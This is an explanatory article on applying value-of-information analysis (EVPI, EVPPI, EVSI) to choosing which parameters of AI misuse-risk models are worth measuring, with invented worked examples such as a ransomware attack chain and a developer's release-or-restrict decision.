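# Value of information and the choice of which AI risk parameters to measure

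## Risk models for AI and the judgements inside them

Value-of-information analysis, a method from decision theory, estimates how much a decision-maker would gain by learning something before choosing. Health economists use it to judge which clinical questions deserve a trial. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. They can test AI systems directly, run experiments with volunteers, or collect reports of misuse and accidents, but they lack the resources to do all of this for every system and every danger. To rank the options, they need a way to connect a measurement to a decision. The usual candidate is a risk model, a calculation that breaks a harm into steps and quantities and combines them into a probability or an expected loss.

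*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces risk modeling to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose engineers split a reactor disaster into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the probabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but it does not define the phrase. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on what it should mean.

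### From a scenario to a distribution of harm

A risk model starts with a scenario that specifies who does what to whom. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed method so far in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They describe each scenario by an actor, a target and a method of attack, and their categories allow 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone. They narrow these down by asking which have happened before, which are plausible (hobbyists rarely attack well-guarded defence networks) and where AI would help an attacker most.

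Each surviving scenario gets its own model, usually in this form:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The four factors are the model's parameters, or nodes, which are uncertain quantities that someone has to estimate. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combine actors and attempts into one number. They calculate the harm with and without AI and take the difference. Anyone modelling the release of an AI system needs that difference, because some harm, such as criminal attacks on companies, would occur without AI.

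The chance that an attack succeeds usually depends on several steps, all of which must go right for the attacker. In an invented ransomware scenario, 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year to lock a firm's computers and demand payment, and each success does $2 million of damage.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Install malware unnoticed | 0.25 | 0.40 |
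| Disable the backups | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Lock the systems before anyone intervenes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whole chain (product) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $60 million |

The chance of success triples even though no single step improves by more than 15 percentage points, because the gains multiply. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having worked. Where an attacker has alternative routes, the modeller calculates the chance that at least one works. If the routes are independent, a 20% chance of getting in by a phishing email and a 12.5% chance through a software flaw give a combined chance of 1 − (0.8 × 0.875) = 0.3.

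These numbers are uncertain, so Murray and colleagues ask experts for ranges. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The modellers then fit a probability distribution to the answers. For quantities such as attempts per year, the distribution's mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are its lower and upper limits and m is its most likely value. With limits of 1 and 21 attempts and a most likely value of 5, the mean is 7. It is higher than the most likely value because the upper tail is longer, and this matters because expected loss is calculated from the mean.

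Monte Carlo simulation then combines the distributions. A computer draws a random value for every parameter, runs the chain with those values, records the harm and repeats the process many times. The recorded results form a distribution of yearly harm, which gives estimates such as "a 10% probability of more than $1 billion in damage". In the version by Murray and colleagues, all the values in one draw come from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about every step produces high totals, and the final distribution reflects the disagreement between experts.

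The weakest mathematical assumption in most of these models is that the parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, since an AI system that writes good malware is probably also good at evading detection. The assumption can change the result substantially. If two steps each have an even chance of being easy (a 0.9 chance of passing) or hard (0.1), and they vary independently, the average chance of passing both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they are always easy or hard together, it is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Modelling such links requires much more estimation, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form forty-five.

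### Why most of the inputs are judgements

Three kinds of measurement could in principle supply the numbers. An uplift trial compares how well people do the same task with and without access to an AI system; the increase in success due to the system is the uplift. A capability evaluation tests an AI system directly to find out what it can do, often with a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score). Incident tracking collects reports of real events in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did.

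Benchmark scores, uplift trials and incident reports all leave gaps. A benchmark score shows that a capability exists, but gives little idea of how often criminals will use it or how much damage they will do. Uplift trials measure something closer to the quantity used in the risk model, but Murray and colleagues point out that they are expensive and that their results apply to one AI system, and better systems soon replace it. Incident reports are scarce, and the common databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part. The worst harms have not happened, so there are no incidents of them to count.

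So the modellers ask experts for estimates. In the procedure that Murray and colleagues follow, specialists make estimates alone, discuss and revise them, and then pool the results. An expert might be asked to suppose that a certain coding task is the hardest that some AI system can solve, and then judge how likely a criminal group with that system would be to develop a particular kind of malware. The expert repeats this for about five levels of capability and for most of the parameters in the model. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field under attack, and there are few such people.

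Murray and colleagues ran one small check on the quality of the experts' estimates. They altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasoning behind them, and sent the set to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to all three. This is encouraging about the specialist, but it was only one person reviewing estimates for attacks without AI, and planted errors are easier to catch than unintentional ones. They have also tried using language models as the experts. The simulated experts gave similar estimates when two different benchmarks measured the same skill, and their estimates closely tracked those of one of two human groups. This consistency is somewhat reassuring but does not establish accuracy, and Jackson and colleagues worry that asking AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems is circular.

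Anterola and colleagues are unusually frank about their inputs, describing every parameter value in their model of cyber risk as an "author-calibrated" prior meant for illustration. These values include the number of attacks, the chances of success and the factor by which harm changes when a developer publishes a model's weights (the files needed to run it) instead of selling access online.

### Priors, and estimates that rest on little else

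A prior is the probability distribution that an analyst assigns to a parameter before a study. It may come from expert judgement, older data or both, and the study's results become part of the prior for the next one. The prior's weight relative to new data matters most.

Suppose an expert's prior for the chance of success at one step has a mean of 10%, and the expert holds it as firmly as if they had watched 20 attempts and seen 2 succeed. A study then observes 2 more attempts, of which 1 succeeds. The updated estimate is (2 + 1)/(20 + 2), or just under 14%, and 20 of the 22 attempts behind it come from the prior. Such an estimate is prior-dominated, meaning that it rests almost wholly on the prior because there are few or no data. If the study had observed 200 attempts with 100 successes, the estimate would have moved to (2 + 100)/(20 + 200), about 46%, and the expert's opinion would have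 little influence.

Cybercrime has the best records of any domain, but the range of estimated damage is still wide. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of about $500 billion in global damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. They propose no quantitative threshold for biological weapons because they judge the evidence too thin to support one.

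Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, and checking a finished AI risk model against events in the same way would expose a bad prior. Jackson and colleagues see no such test for AI catastrophes, because the models exist to help prevent the events that would validate them. Near misses might be used instead, but they are poorly documented. At least for now, a developer or regulator therefore has to act on estimates that depend mostly on their priors, however precise the simulated distribution looks.

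### How a threshold turns an estimate into a choice

Acting on an estimate of harm requires comparing it with a threshold. In 1975, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer described such a threshold for medicine, the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. By the formulas in *The threshold model revisited*, this probability equals the cost of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that cost and the benefit of treating a sick one. A cheap, safe and effective drug has a low threshold, so a doctor may reasonably give it on a slight suspicion of disease.

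The decision threshold in a risk model is the same idea: the level of estimated risk at which the better choice changes, for example from releasing an AI system to restricting it. Return to the ransomware scenario. The AI system adds $40 million a year to expected harm. Suppose that the developer could restrict it to vetted customers, that this would remove all of the added harm, and that it would cost legitimate users $30 million a year in lost benefits. The threshold is then $30 million of added harm, the estimate lies above it, and the developer should restrict. With the other numbers fixed, the same threshold can be put in terms of the chance of success, p:

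1,000 attempts × $2 million × (p − 0.01) = $30 million, so p = 0.025

Above 2.5% the developer restricts, and below it the developer releases. The estimate was 3%.

Real thresholds are seldom this explicit. Some industries use numerical limits instead of comparing costs. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Where AI companies have defined what is too dangerous to release, they have done so by what a system can do, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Ziosi and colleagues describe these capability thresholds as a proxy that leaves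 out much of what determines harm, such as who the attackers are. Two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define a catastrophic event as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. But neither law sets how probable such an event must be before a developer has to act, so neither contains a decision threshold in the sense used here.

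### Information that can change a choice

A study of p is worth nothing for this decision if every possible result would leave the estimate above 2.5%, because the developer would restrict the system anyway. But suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the study lowers the estimate to 2%. The developer would then release the system, accepting $20 million of added harm to avoid a $30 million loss, and come out $10 million ahead. The study's expected value is a quarter of that, or $2.5 million for a year's decision, before subtracting its cost.

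The study's value can change with the decision it informs, even if the uncertainty stays the same. If restricting the system cost only $5 million a year, the threshold would drop to 1.25%, so a result of 2% would no longer change the choice and the study would be worth nothing.

The central idea of value-of-information analysis is that information is worth something only if it could change a decision. Doctors have a working version of this idea, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how the patient is managed. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* gives the general definition, which is the expected loss under current information minus the expected loss with the new information.

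The formal theory goes back to *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), by the Harvard scholars Raiffa and Schlaifer. The book deals with sampling, where the practical difficulty is knowing how much data to pay for before acting. It covers the value of information and opportunity loss, the amount by which a choice falls short of the best one available. In 1966, "Information Value Theory", a paper by the engineer Ronald Howard, took up the idea and distinguished it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, whose measure of information depends only on probabilities. Howard gave the example that losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper would carry the same amount of information if they were equally probable, although only one would matter much to the person concerned.

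Health research took up the method most thoroughly. Meltzer, Hoomans and Chung (2011), in *Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research*, describe how analysts use it to find the parameters in a medical model that most deserve study. Its use in AI risk is recent and a little loose. Murray and colleagues recommend spending assessment effort on the experiments with the highest value of information, but they define these as the ones that could most increase or decrease uncertainty about the risk. By that standard, the study of p would be equally attractive whether restricting the system cost $30 million or $5 million.

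## What it is worth to know one parameter exactly

In the ransomware scenario, the study of p had value because one possible result would have changed the developer's choice. Decision analysts generalise that calculation with two quantities. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning every parameter exactly before deciding. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning one parameter, or one group of parameters, exactly while the others remain uncertain.

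Suppose that restricting an AI system costs $150 million a year, and that releasing it does harm of either $10 million (probability 0.9) or $910 million (probability 0.1). The expected harm is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 910 = $100 million, so a developer that minimises expected loss releases the system. If it knew which harm would occur, it would release in the mild case and restrict in the severe one, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 150 = $24 million. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference, $76 million, all of which comes from the 10% chance that the harm is severe and releasing is the wrong choice.

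In general, write B(d, θ) for the payoff of option d when the parameters have the values θ, and E for the probability-weighted average. Then

EVPI = E[max over d of B(d, θ)] − max over d of E[B(d, θ)]

The two terms apply the same operations in a different order. In the first, the decision-maker learns θ and then picks the best option. In the second, the decision-maker has to pick one option for all values of θ, so the best choice is the one with the highest average.

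For EVPPI, split θ into φ, the parameter to be learned, and ψ, all the rest:

EVPPI(φ) = E over φ of {max over d of E[B(d, φ, ψ) given φ]} − max over d of E[B(d, φ, ψ)]

To calculate the first term, we start with each possible value of φ, average each option's payoff over what remains unknown, and pick the option with the highest average. We then average these highest payoffs over φ, because we don't know in advance which value it has. The result is the expected payoff of the best choice after learning φ. Subtracting the best expected payoff available now gives the value of learning φ. *Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value of Information* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2015) writes EVPPI in this form for health economics, where the options are treatments.

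Neither EVPI nor EVPPI can be negative, since a decision-maker who learns something useless can still make the original choice. EVPPI can never exceed EVPI. Because real studies leave some doubt, EVPPI is an upper limit on the worth of any study that bears on φ alone. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017) use this property in *Value of Information* when deciding which surveys would most improve estimates of HIV prevalence. If a proposed study costs more than this limit, it can be rejected without working out how accurate it would be.

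In what follows, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) covers only exact knowledge of the parameters. The number of attacks that criminals tend to launch in a year is a parameter that research could in principle determine, but the number they will launch next year also depends on luck. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how large the difference can be with an invented choice between three systems that protect against an uncertain load. Knowing every parameter exactly would be worth €0.92 million. Also knowing the largest future load would raise this to €2.3 million, but no study could supply that knowledge.

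Both formulas also average monetary outcomes, which is right for a risk-neutral decision-maker. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, describes an oil well with an expected profit of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. Perfect information about the well is worth $3.96 million to a risk-neutral company and $4.90 million to a moderately risk-averse one. But Bickel also cites a proof that when the risky option is no better on average than the safe one, a risk-averse decision-maker would never pay more for perfect information than a risk-neutral one.

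### Four parameters against one restriction

Take an invented AI system whose release does harm through four factors:

yearly harm = attempts × uplift × safeguard failure × harm per success

Misuse attempts average 2,500 a year, and uplift averages 5 percentage points. The developer's safeguards fail in 20% of attempts on average, and each success does $4 million of damage on average. These four quantities are independent, so the expected harm, m, is the product of their means, 2,500 × 0.05 × 0.2 × $4 million = $100 million a year. The developer can remove all the harm by restricting the system, at a cost K of $150 million a year in lost benefits. Since m is below K, the developer's best choice for now is to release.

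Each parameter has a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm is normally distributed. The standard deviation of that logarithm, the log-sd s, measures how many-fold uncertain the parameter is. With a log-sd of 0.6, the 90% interval runs from the median divided by 2.7 to the median times 2.7. With a log-sd of 1.5, the factor is about 12, so the interval for attempts runs from roughly 70 to 9,600 a year. The lognormal is an imperfect choice for a probability, since about one draw in 700 would put the safeguards' failure rate above 100%, but it keeps the algebra simple because a product of independent lognormals is also lognormal.

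Now let the developer learn the true number of attempts. If it is x times the mean, expected harm becomes M = x × $100 million, because the other three factors still stand at their averages. M therefore has the same log-sd as attempts and a mean of m. If M turns out below K, the developer releases as before and the knowledge has gained nothing. If M turns out above K, the developer restricts, and so pays K instead of suffering M. Harms count as negative payoffs, so the best payoff now is −m, and the expected best payoff after learning is −E[min(M, K)]. The difference is

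EVPPI = m − E[min(M, K)] = E[max(M − K, 0)]

where the last step uses the fact that M averages m. For a lognormal M this average has a closed formula:

EVPPI = m·N(d1) − K·N(d2)

d1 = [ln(m/K) + s²/2]/s and d2 = d1 − s

N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Each piece has a meaning. N(d2) is the chance that M exceeds K, in other words the chance that the knowledge changes the choice. The term m·N(d1) is the part of expected harm that comes from those cases, and K·N(d2) is the expected cost of restricting in them. For attempts:

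d1 = (−0.405 + 1.125)/1.5 = 0.480 and d2 = 0.480 − 1.5 = −1.020

EVPPI = 100 × 0.6843 − 150 × 0.1538 = 68.43 − 23.07 = $45.4 million a year

The formula has the same form as the standard price of a call option because the developer can pay K to avoid the harm, and will do so only if the harm turns out to be larger than K. *Cost-Volume-Profit Analysis and the Value of Information* (Richardson and Wesolowsky, 1977) derives an equivalent expression for a firm deciding whether to launch a product with a fixed cost and lognormal sales and profit margin. It also covers the opposite case, where m is above K. The developer then restricts by default, and the value of learning a parameter is the same expression minus (m − K).

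The same formula gives the EVPI. Learning all four parameters reveals the whole product, whose log-sd is √(1.5² + 1.0² + 0.8² + 0.6²) = 2.06.

| Learned exactly | Log-sd | Chance that the choice changes | Average gain when it does ($ million) | Value ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1.5 | 15% | 295 | 45.4 |
| Harm per success | 1.0 | 18% | 144 | 26.4 |
| Uplift | 0.8 | 18% | 101 | 18.4 |
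| Safeguard failure | 0.6 | 16% | 65 | 10.7 |
| All four (EVPI) | 2.06 | 11% | 577 | 63.3 |

Parameters with larger log-sds are worth more to learn, but they are not always more likely to change the developer's choice. Attempts are the parameter least likely to change the choice, yet the most valuable to learn, because when they do change it, expected harm is usually far above $150 million. The chance of changing the decision is therefore a poor substitute for value. Straub and colleagues also found this in a three-system example, where two parameters had 37% and 36% chances of changing the decision, but the one with the 36% chance was worth €459,000 to learn and the other €336,000. Heath and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a wrong choice between two treatments may matter so little that there is no point in agonising over it.

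The log-sds in the table are expert judgements. If the experts are overconfident about a parameter, an analyst who uses their estimates will undervalue measuring it and tend to steer research away from it. If the log-sd for uplift should be 1.2 rather than 0.8, learning uplift exactly would be worth $34.2 million, nearly double the figure in the table.

### Why the four values do not add up to EVPI

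The four separate values sum to $100.8 million, but this sum is meaningless as a budget. It is far above the EVPI of $63.3 million and even above the $100 million of expected harm, and no information can save the developer more than the harm it expects to suffer.

The EVPPIs overlap because each measures what one parameter is worth to someone who will learn nothing else. If attempts and harm per success are both far above average, learning either one would make the developer restrict, so both EVPPIs include the full value of preventing the same loss. Learning attempts alone is worth $45.4 million, and learning harm per success as well raises the total to $55.6 million. Harm per success therefore adds $10.2 million, compared with $26.4 million on its own. Learning uplift next adds $5.2 million, and learning safeguard failure after that adds $2.6 million.

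The values of learning each parameter separately can also sum to less than the value of learning all of them. If restricting the system cost $1 billion a year, as it might if many businesses depended on it, the four separate values would sum to $11.6 million, while EVPI would be $30.7 million. The threshold for restricting would then be ten times the current expected harm. A finding about one parameter would rarely raise expected harm that far, but two moderately bad findings together could. Learning both attempts and harm per success would be worth $20.7 million, while their separate values would sum to $11.5 million.

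Both patterns are known in the general theory. Straub and colleagues note that the value of a group can be less or more than the sum of its members' values, and Bickel cites a 1989 proof that this holds even for independent uncertainties. A research programme that will study several parameters therefore has to be valued as a group, and a parameter that looks worthless alone may still be worth including.

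### Distance from the threshold

The same formula gives very different values when only K changes.

| Value of learning ($ million a year) | K = 100 | K = 150 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 54.7 | 45.4 | 10.5 |
| Harm per success | 38.3 | 26.4 | 1.0 |
| Uplift | 31.1 | 18.4 | 0.14 |
| Safeguard failure | 23.6 | 10.7 | 0.003 |
| All four (EVPI) | 69.7 | 63.3 | 30.7 |

The AI system and the experts' uncertainty are the same in every column, but the value of knowing uplift exactly falls from $18.4 million to about $140,000, a factor of more than 130. At K = 1,000, the developer would restrict only if uplift were at least ten times its mean, or 50 percentage points instead of 5, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,000 under the prior. The value falls just as steeply when restricting costs much less. If it cost only $10 million, the developer would restrict by default, and knowing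 uplift exactly would be worth about $14,000.

How far the estimate lies from the threshold therefore matters as much as how uncertain the parameter is. Knowing attempts exactly at K = 1,000 is worth about the same as knowing safeguard failure at K = 150, although attempts are uncertain by a factor of 12 in each direction and safeguard failure by a factor of less than 3. The relative difference in value between parameters also grows with distance. When the threshold equals expected harm, knowing attempts is worth 2.3 times as much as knowing safeguard failure. This ratio rises to a little over 4 at K = 150 and nearly 4,000 at K = 1,000.

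Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021) found this pattern in an engineering reliability problem, described in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*. They analysed the choice between accepting a structure as it stands and paying to strengthen it. The threshold failure probability for this choice is the cost of strengthening divided by the cost of a failure. They compared an input that strongly influences failure (0.8 on a standard index that runs up to 1) with one that influences it weakly (0.35). When the failure probability was exactly at a threshold of 1 in 1,000, knowing the strong input exactly was worth twice as much as knowing the weak one. When the failure probability was 1 in 100 and the threshold was unchanged, it was worth 34 times as much.

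The value of knowing a parameter exactly can depend on an assumption that seems to have little to do with the science, such as the discount rate. Straub and colleagues (2025) studied a proposed flood-detention basin on the Danube in Bavaria, using an intermediate version of a model with 14 uncertain factors. The model favoured building the basin, with an expected net benefit of €6.8 million. Learning the size of indirect flood damage exactly was worth €215,000, and learning the height error of the dikes was worth €200. Those figures assume a discount rate of 2% a year. At 1%, the net benefit rises to €27.7 million and the value of learning any of the 14 factors drops to practically nothing. Indirect damage still accounts for as much of the variation in the model's output as before, but knowing it exactly would barely improve the decision.

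Each of these decisions is made once for everyone, and decisions made case by case behave differently. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, studied a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors might use it to decide which patients to treat more aggressively. With data on 1,000 patients, EVPI reached zero only at implausible treatment thresholds, above a predicted risk of 85%. This is probably because patients differ, so at almost any threshold some have a predicted risk close to it. A developer that vets customers one at a time is probably closer to this situation than one that releases or withholds a whole system.

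### Where the ranking stops following the log-sds

In the example, the most uncertain parameter is the most valuable to know exactly at every K, because the formula always rises with s when m and K stay fixed. Ranking parameters by log-sd works when they are independent lognormal factors that multiply and the options' payoffs depend only on the total harm. Each of these conditions can fail in an AI risk model. Bickel warns that general rules of this kind have a bad record, and cites a 1974 proof that greater uncertainty need not make information more valuable.

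Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, given that Jackson, Raman and colleagues rarely find it justified. Suppose attackers make more attempts with systems that help them more, so that the logarithms of uplift and attempts have a correlation of 0.5. Learning uplift then also shifts the estimate of attempts, and the log-sd of uplift in the formula rises from 0.8 to an effective 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.55. If expected harm stays at $100 million and K at $150 million, the value of knowing uplift exactly rises from $18.4 million to $47.1 million. That is more than the value of knowing harm per success, even though harm per success has a larger log-sd of its own. A negative correlation has the opposite effect. If the developer guards most heavily against the tasks where uplift is greatest, giving uplift and safeguard failure a correlation of −0.5, the effective log-sd of uplift is 0.8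 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 and its value falls to $7.1 million. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou found a milder effect in a structure with two equally uncertain inputs, its strength and the error in the model of its load. Each had 25% of the summed value when all inputs were independent. Once some inputs were correlated, the load error had 24% and the strength 15%.

Having several options can change the ranking of parameters when the options act on different ones. Suppose the developer can also spend $40 million a year on new safeguards that are known to fail 10% of the time. Expected harm halves to $50 million, for a total of $90 million, compared with $100 million for releasing with the present safeguards and $150 million for restricting. It now matters most whether the present safeguards fail less than 18% of the time, because below that rate they are the better choice. Learning their failure rate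 is worth $17.7 million and learning uplift is worth $14.3 million, although uplift is more uncertain. A third option that removed a fixed share of all harm would not have changed the ranking.

The three protection systems in the 2025 paper by Straub and colleagues are a starker case. The systems' capacities have the same standard deviation, but learning the capacity is worth €459,000 for the cheapest system, €81,000 for the middle one and nothing for the most expensive. The middle system is the best choice on current knowledge. The cheapest is the most valuable to learn about because it would save €2 million in construction if it proved strong enough. Learning the cost of a failure, the parameter with the widest proportional uncertainty, is worth only €2,000.

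When there are several options, a parameter can also affect the estimate for every option without changing which one is best. Switzerland compared three sites for burying nuclear waste, and one criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The average rate at which the rock is rising strongly affects that probability at all three sites. But Nördlich Lägern has the lowest probability whatever the rate, so learning the rate has no value for choosing a site on this criterion. Straub and colleagues found that every other parameter had zero value too.

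The last condition is that the factors multiply. If harm is instead the sum of separate routes, the share of harm that passes through a factor can matter more than how uncertain the factor is. Suppose one route contributes $90 million of expected harm and another contributes $10 million, and K is again $150 million. Knowing a factor in the large route exactly is worth $8.8 million if its log-sd is 0.6. Knowing a factor in the small route exactly is worth only $1.7 million, even with a log-sd of 1.5, because tripling the harm from that route would raise the total to only $120 million.

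In models that mix sums, products and failure conditions, the ranking of parameters can also depend on the threshold. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou examined a column under two bending forces and a vertical load, with partly correlated inputs. When strengthening cost a thousandth as much as a failure, the vertical load was the least valuable of the four inputs to know, with 8% of the summed value. When it cost a tenth as much, the vertical load ranked second, with 28%, so a ranking made for one decision would have misled an engineer facing the other. Analysts usually estimate EVPPI for such models from simulation output, since the average of a maximum is hard to work out by hand and there is seldom a closed formula.

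## What a real study is worth

Research on a parameter can be worth at most as much as knowing the parameter exactly, and some studies come much closer to that limit than others. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from a particular study of limited size and accuracy. An analyst calculates it before the study produces any data, by working out what each possible result would lead the decision-maker to believe and do. Statisticians call this preposterior analysis.

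### Choosing before the results arrive

In the earlier example, releasing the AI system does harm of either $10 million (probability 0.9) or $910 million (probability 0.1), and restricting it costs $150 million a year. On current knowledge, the developer releases it, at an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose a test raises an alarm 80% of the time if the harm is severe and 10% of the time if it is mild.

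The analyst first calculates the probability of each result. An alarm has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Severe cases account for 0.08 of that 0.17, so an alarm would raise the probability of severe harm from 10% to 47%. The absence of an alarm would lower it to 0.02/0.83, or 2.4%. The developer then chooses again for each result.

| Result | Probability | Chance that harm is severe | Expected harm of releasing ($ million) | Best choice | Expected loss ($ million) |
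|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.17 | 47% | 434 | Restrict | 150 |
| No alarm | 0.83 | 2.4% | 32 | Release | 32 |

The expected loss, averaged over the two results, is $51.8 million, so the test is worth 100 − 51.8 = $48.2 million. Perfect information was worth $76 million. Severe cases that the test misses account for $15.2 million of the $27.8 million difference, and false alarms account for the rest.

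The general formula has the same form as the one for EVPPI, with the study's data y in place of the exact value of the parameter:

EVSI(y) = E over y of {max over d of E[B(d, θ) given y]} − max over d of E[B(d, θ)]

Most studies have far more than two possible results, so analysts simulate the results. They draw parameter values from the prior, generate the data the study would produce if those values were true, update the prior on each simulated dataset and record the best choice. The updating is slow, because each dataset can require thousands of further simulations. *A Nonparametric Approach for Estimating the Effective Sample Size in Gaussian Approximation* (Li, Jalal and Heath, 2025) replaces the updating step with a regression that predicts the parameter from a summary of the simulated data. In one of the paper's seven test cases, the slow method took nearly five hours and the regression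 took less than a second, and their answers were almost the same.

They use the regression to estimate how many observations a prior is worth. A study that adds n observations to a prior worth n0 resolves a share r = n/(n0 + n) of the prior variance. The expert who held a 10% estimate as firmly as if they had watched 20 attempts had n0 = 20. Observing two more attempts would resolve 9% of the prior variance, and observing 200 more would resolve 91%.

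### The four parameters again

For a lognormal parameter, r is a share of the variance of the logarithm. A study that resolves a share r splits the parameter's log-variance, s², into two parts. One part, s²(1 − r), is the uncertainty that will remain afterwards. The other, s²r, measures how far the estimate itself is likely to move when the results come in. Only movement in the estimate can change the developer's choice, so the EVPPI formula gives EVSI once s√r replaces s:

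EVSI = m·N(d1) − K·N(d2)

d1 = [ln(m/K) + s²r/2]/(s√r) and d2 = d1 − s√r

In the four-parameter example, expected harm m is $100 million a year and the cost of restriction K is $150 million. Suppose the developer could pay for one study of each parameter. A survey would establish exactly how many criminal groups are active, but not how often each one attacks. If the number of groups has a log-sd of 0.3, the survey resolves 0.3²/1.5² = 4% of the log-variance in attempts. A trial would measure uplift to within a factor of about 2 in either direction (an error with a log-sd of 0.4), which resolves 0.64/(0.64 + 0.16) = 80% of its log-variance. Hired testers who attack the safeguards would resolve 70% of the log-variance for that parameter, and a handful of insurance claims would resolve 10% for harm per success.

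For the uplift trial, s√r is 0.716, so d1 = −0.209 and d2 = −0.924, and

EVSI = 100 × 0.4173 − 150 × 0.1776 = 41.73 − 26.64 = $15.1 million a year

| Parameter | Log-sd, s | Share resolved, r | Log-variance resolved, s²r | Value if known exactly ($ million a year) | Value of the study ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1.5 | 4% | 0.09 | 45.4 | 1.5 |
| Harm per success | 1.0 | 10% | 0.10 | 26.4 | 1.8 |
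| Uplift | 0.8 | 80% | 0.51 | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Safeguard failure | 0.6 | 70% | 0.25 | 10.7 | 7.2 |

When the parameters are ranked by the value of a real study instead of the value of knowing them exactly, attempts fall from first place to last, and the bottom two parameters move to the top. The ranking follows s²r, the log-variance that a study removes. The survey of criminal groups would remove little, leaving the log-sd of attempts at 1.47, because most of the uncertainty comes from sources the survey does not address.

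The shares are invented, and a study of attempts would restore the old order if it resolved more than about 23% of the log-variance. At that share it would match the uplift trial, since 0.23 × 1.5² is about the same as 0.8 × 0.8². An analyst deciding what to fund should therefore put as much effort into estimating r as into estimating s. Risk modellers ask experts how uncertain a quantity is, but they seldom ask how much of that uncertainty an affordable study would remove.

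The answer also depends on the analyst's prior, which determines both the current choice and the probabilities of the results. If the prior on uplift had a log standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 0.8, the same trial would resolve 90% of the log-variance and be worth $31.8 million.

### Why very small studies can be nearly worthless

If the survey resolved 1% of the log-variance in attempts instead of 4%, its value would drop about 80-fold, from $1.5 million to about $19,000.

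| Share of log-variance in attempts resolved | Value, K = 150 ($ million a year) | Value, K = 100 ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 6.0 |
| 2% | 0.28 | 8.4 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 11.9 |
| 8% | 4.6 | 16.8 |
| 16% | 10.7 | 23.6 |
| 32% | 20.3 | 32.9 |
| 64% | 34.2 | 45.1 |
| 100% | 45.4 | 54.7 |

At K = 150, the estimate has to rise by half before the developer restricts, and a study that resolves 1% will almost never move it that far. Each extra percentage point resolved adds more value than the last until somewhere between 4% and 16%, and less after that. A weak study can be worth exactly zero if its test has only two results. If the alarm in the earlier example sounded in 15% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, it would raise the estimate of expected harm to only $139 million, and the developer would release the system anyway.

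In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate and extend the theorem. It assumes a finite number of possible states of the world and of possible results, and it indexes studies by a number θ, where θ = 0 means that the study reveals nothing. Two further conditions apply:

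- The probability of each result in each state is differentiable in θ at zero, so information does not arrive too suddenly.
- Some best choice is the same for every result at θ = 0, and the choice after each result departs from it continuously as θ rises.

In the proof, a slightly informative study makes some results more likely and others less likely, but at θ = 0 the same action follows every result, so the shift in probabilities alone gains nothing. Any gain must come from adapting the action to the result, and near θ = 0 that gain is a small improvement multiplied by a small change in probability. So unless the information is useless in every amount, its value must show increasing returns over some range. Radner and Stiglitz concluded that people will not buy small quantities of information.

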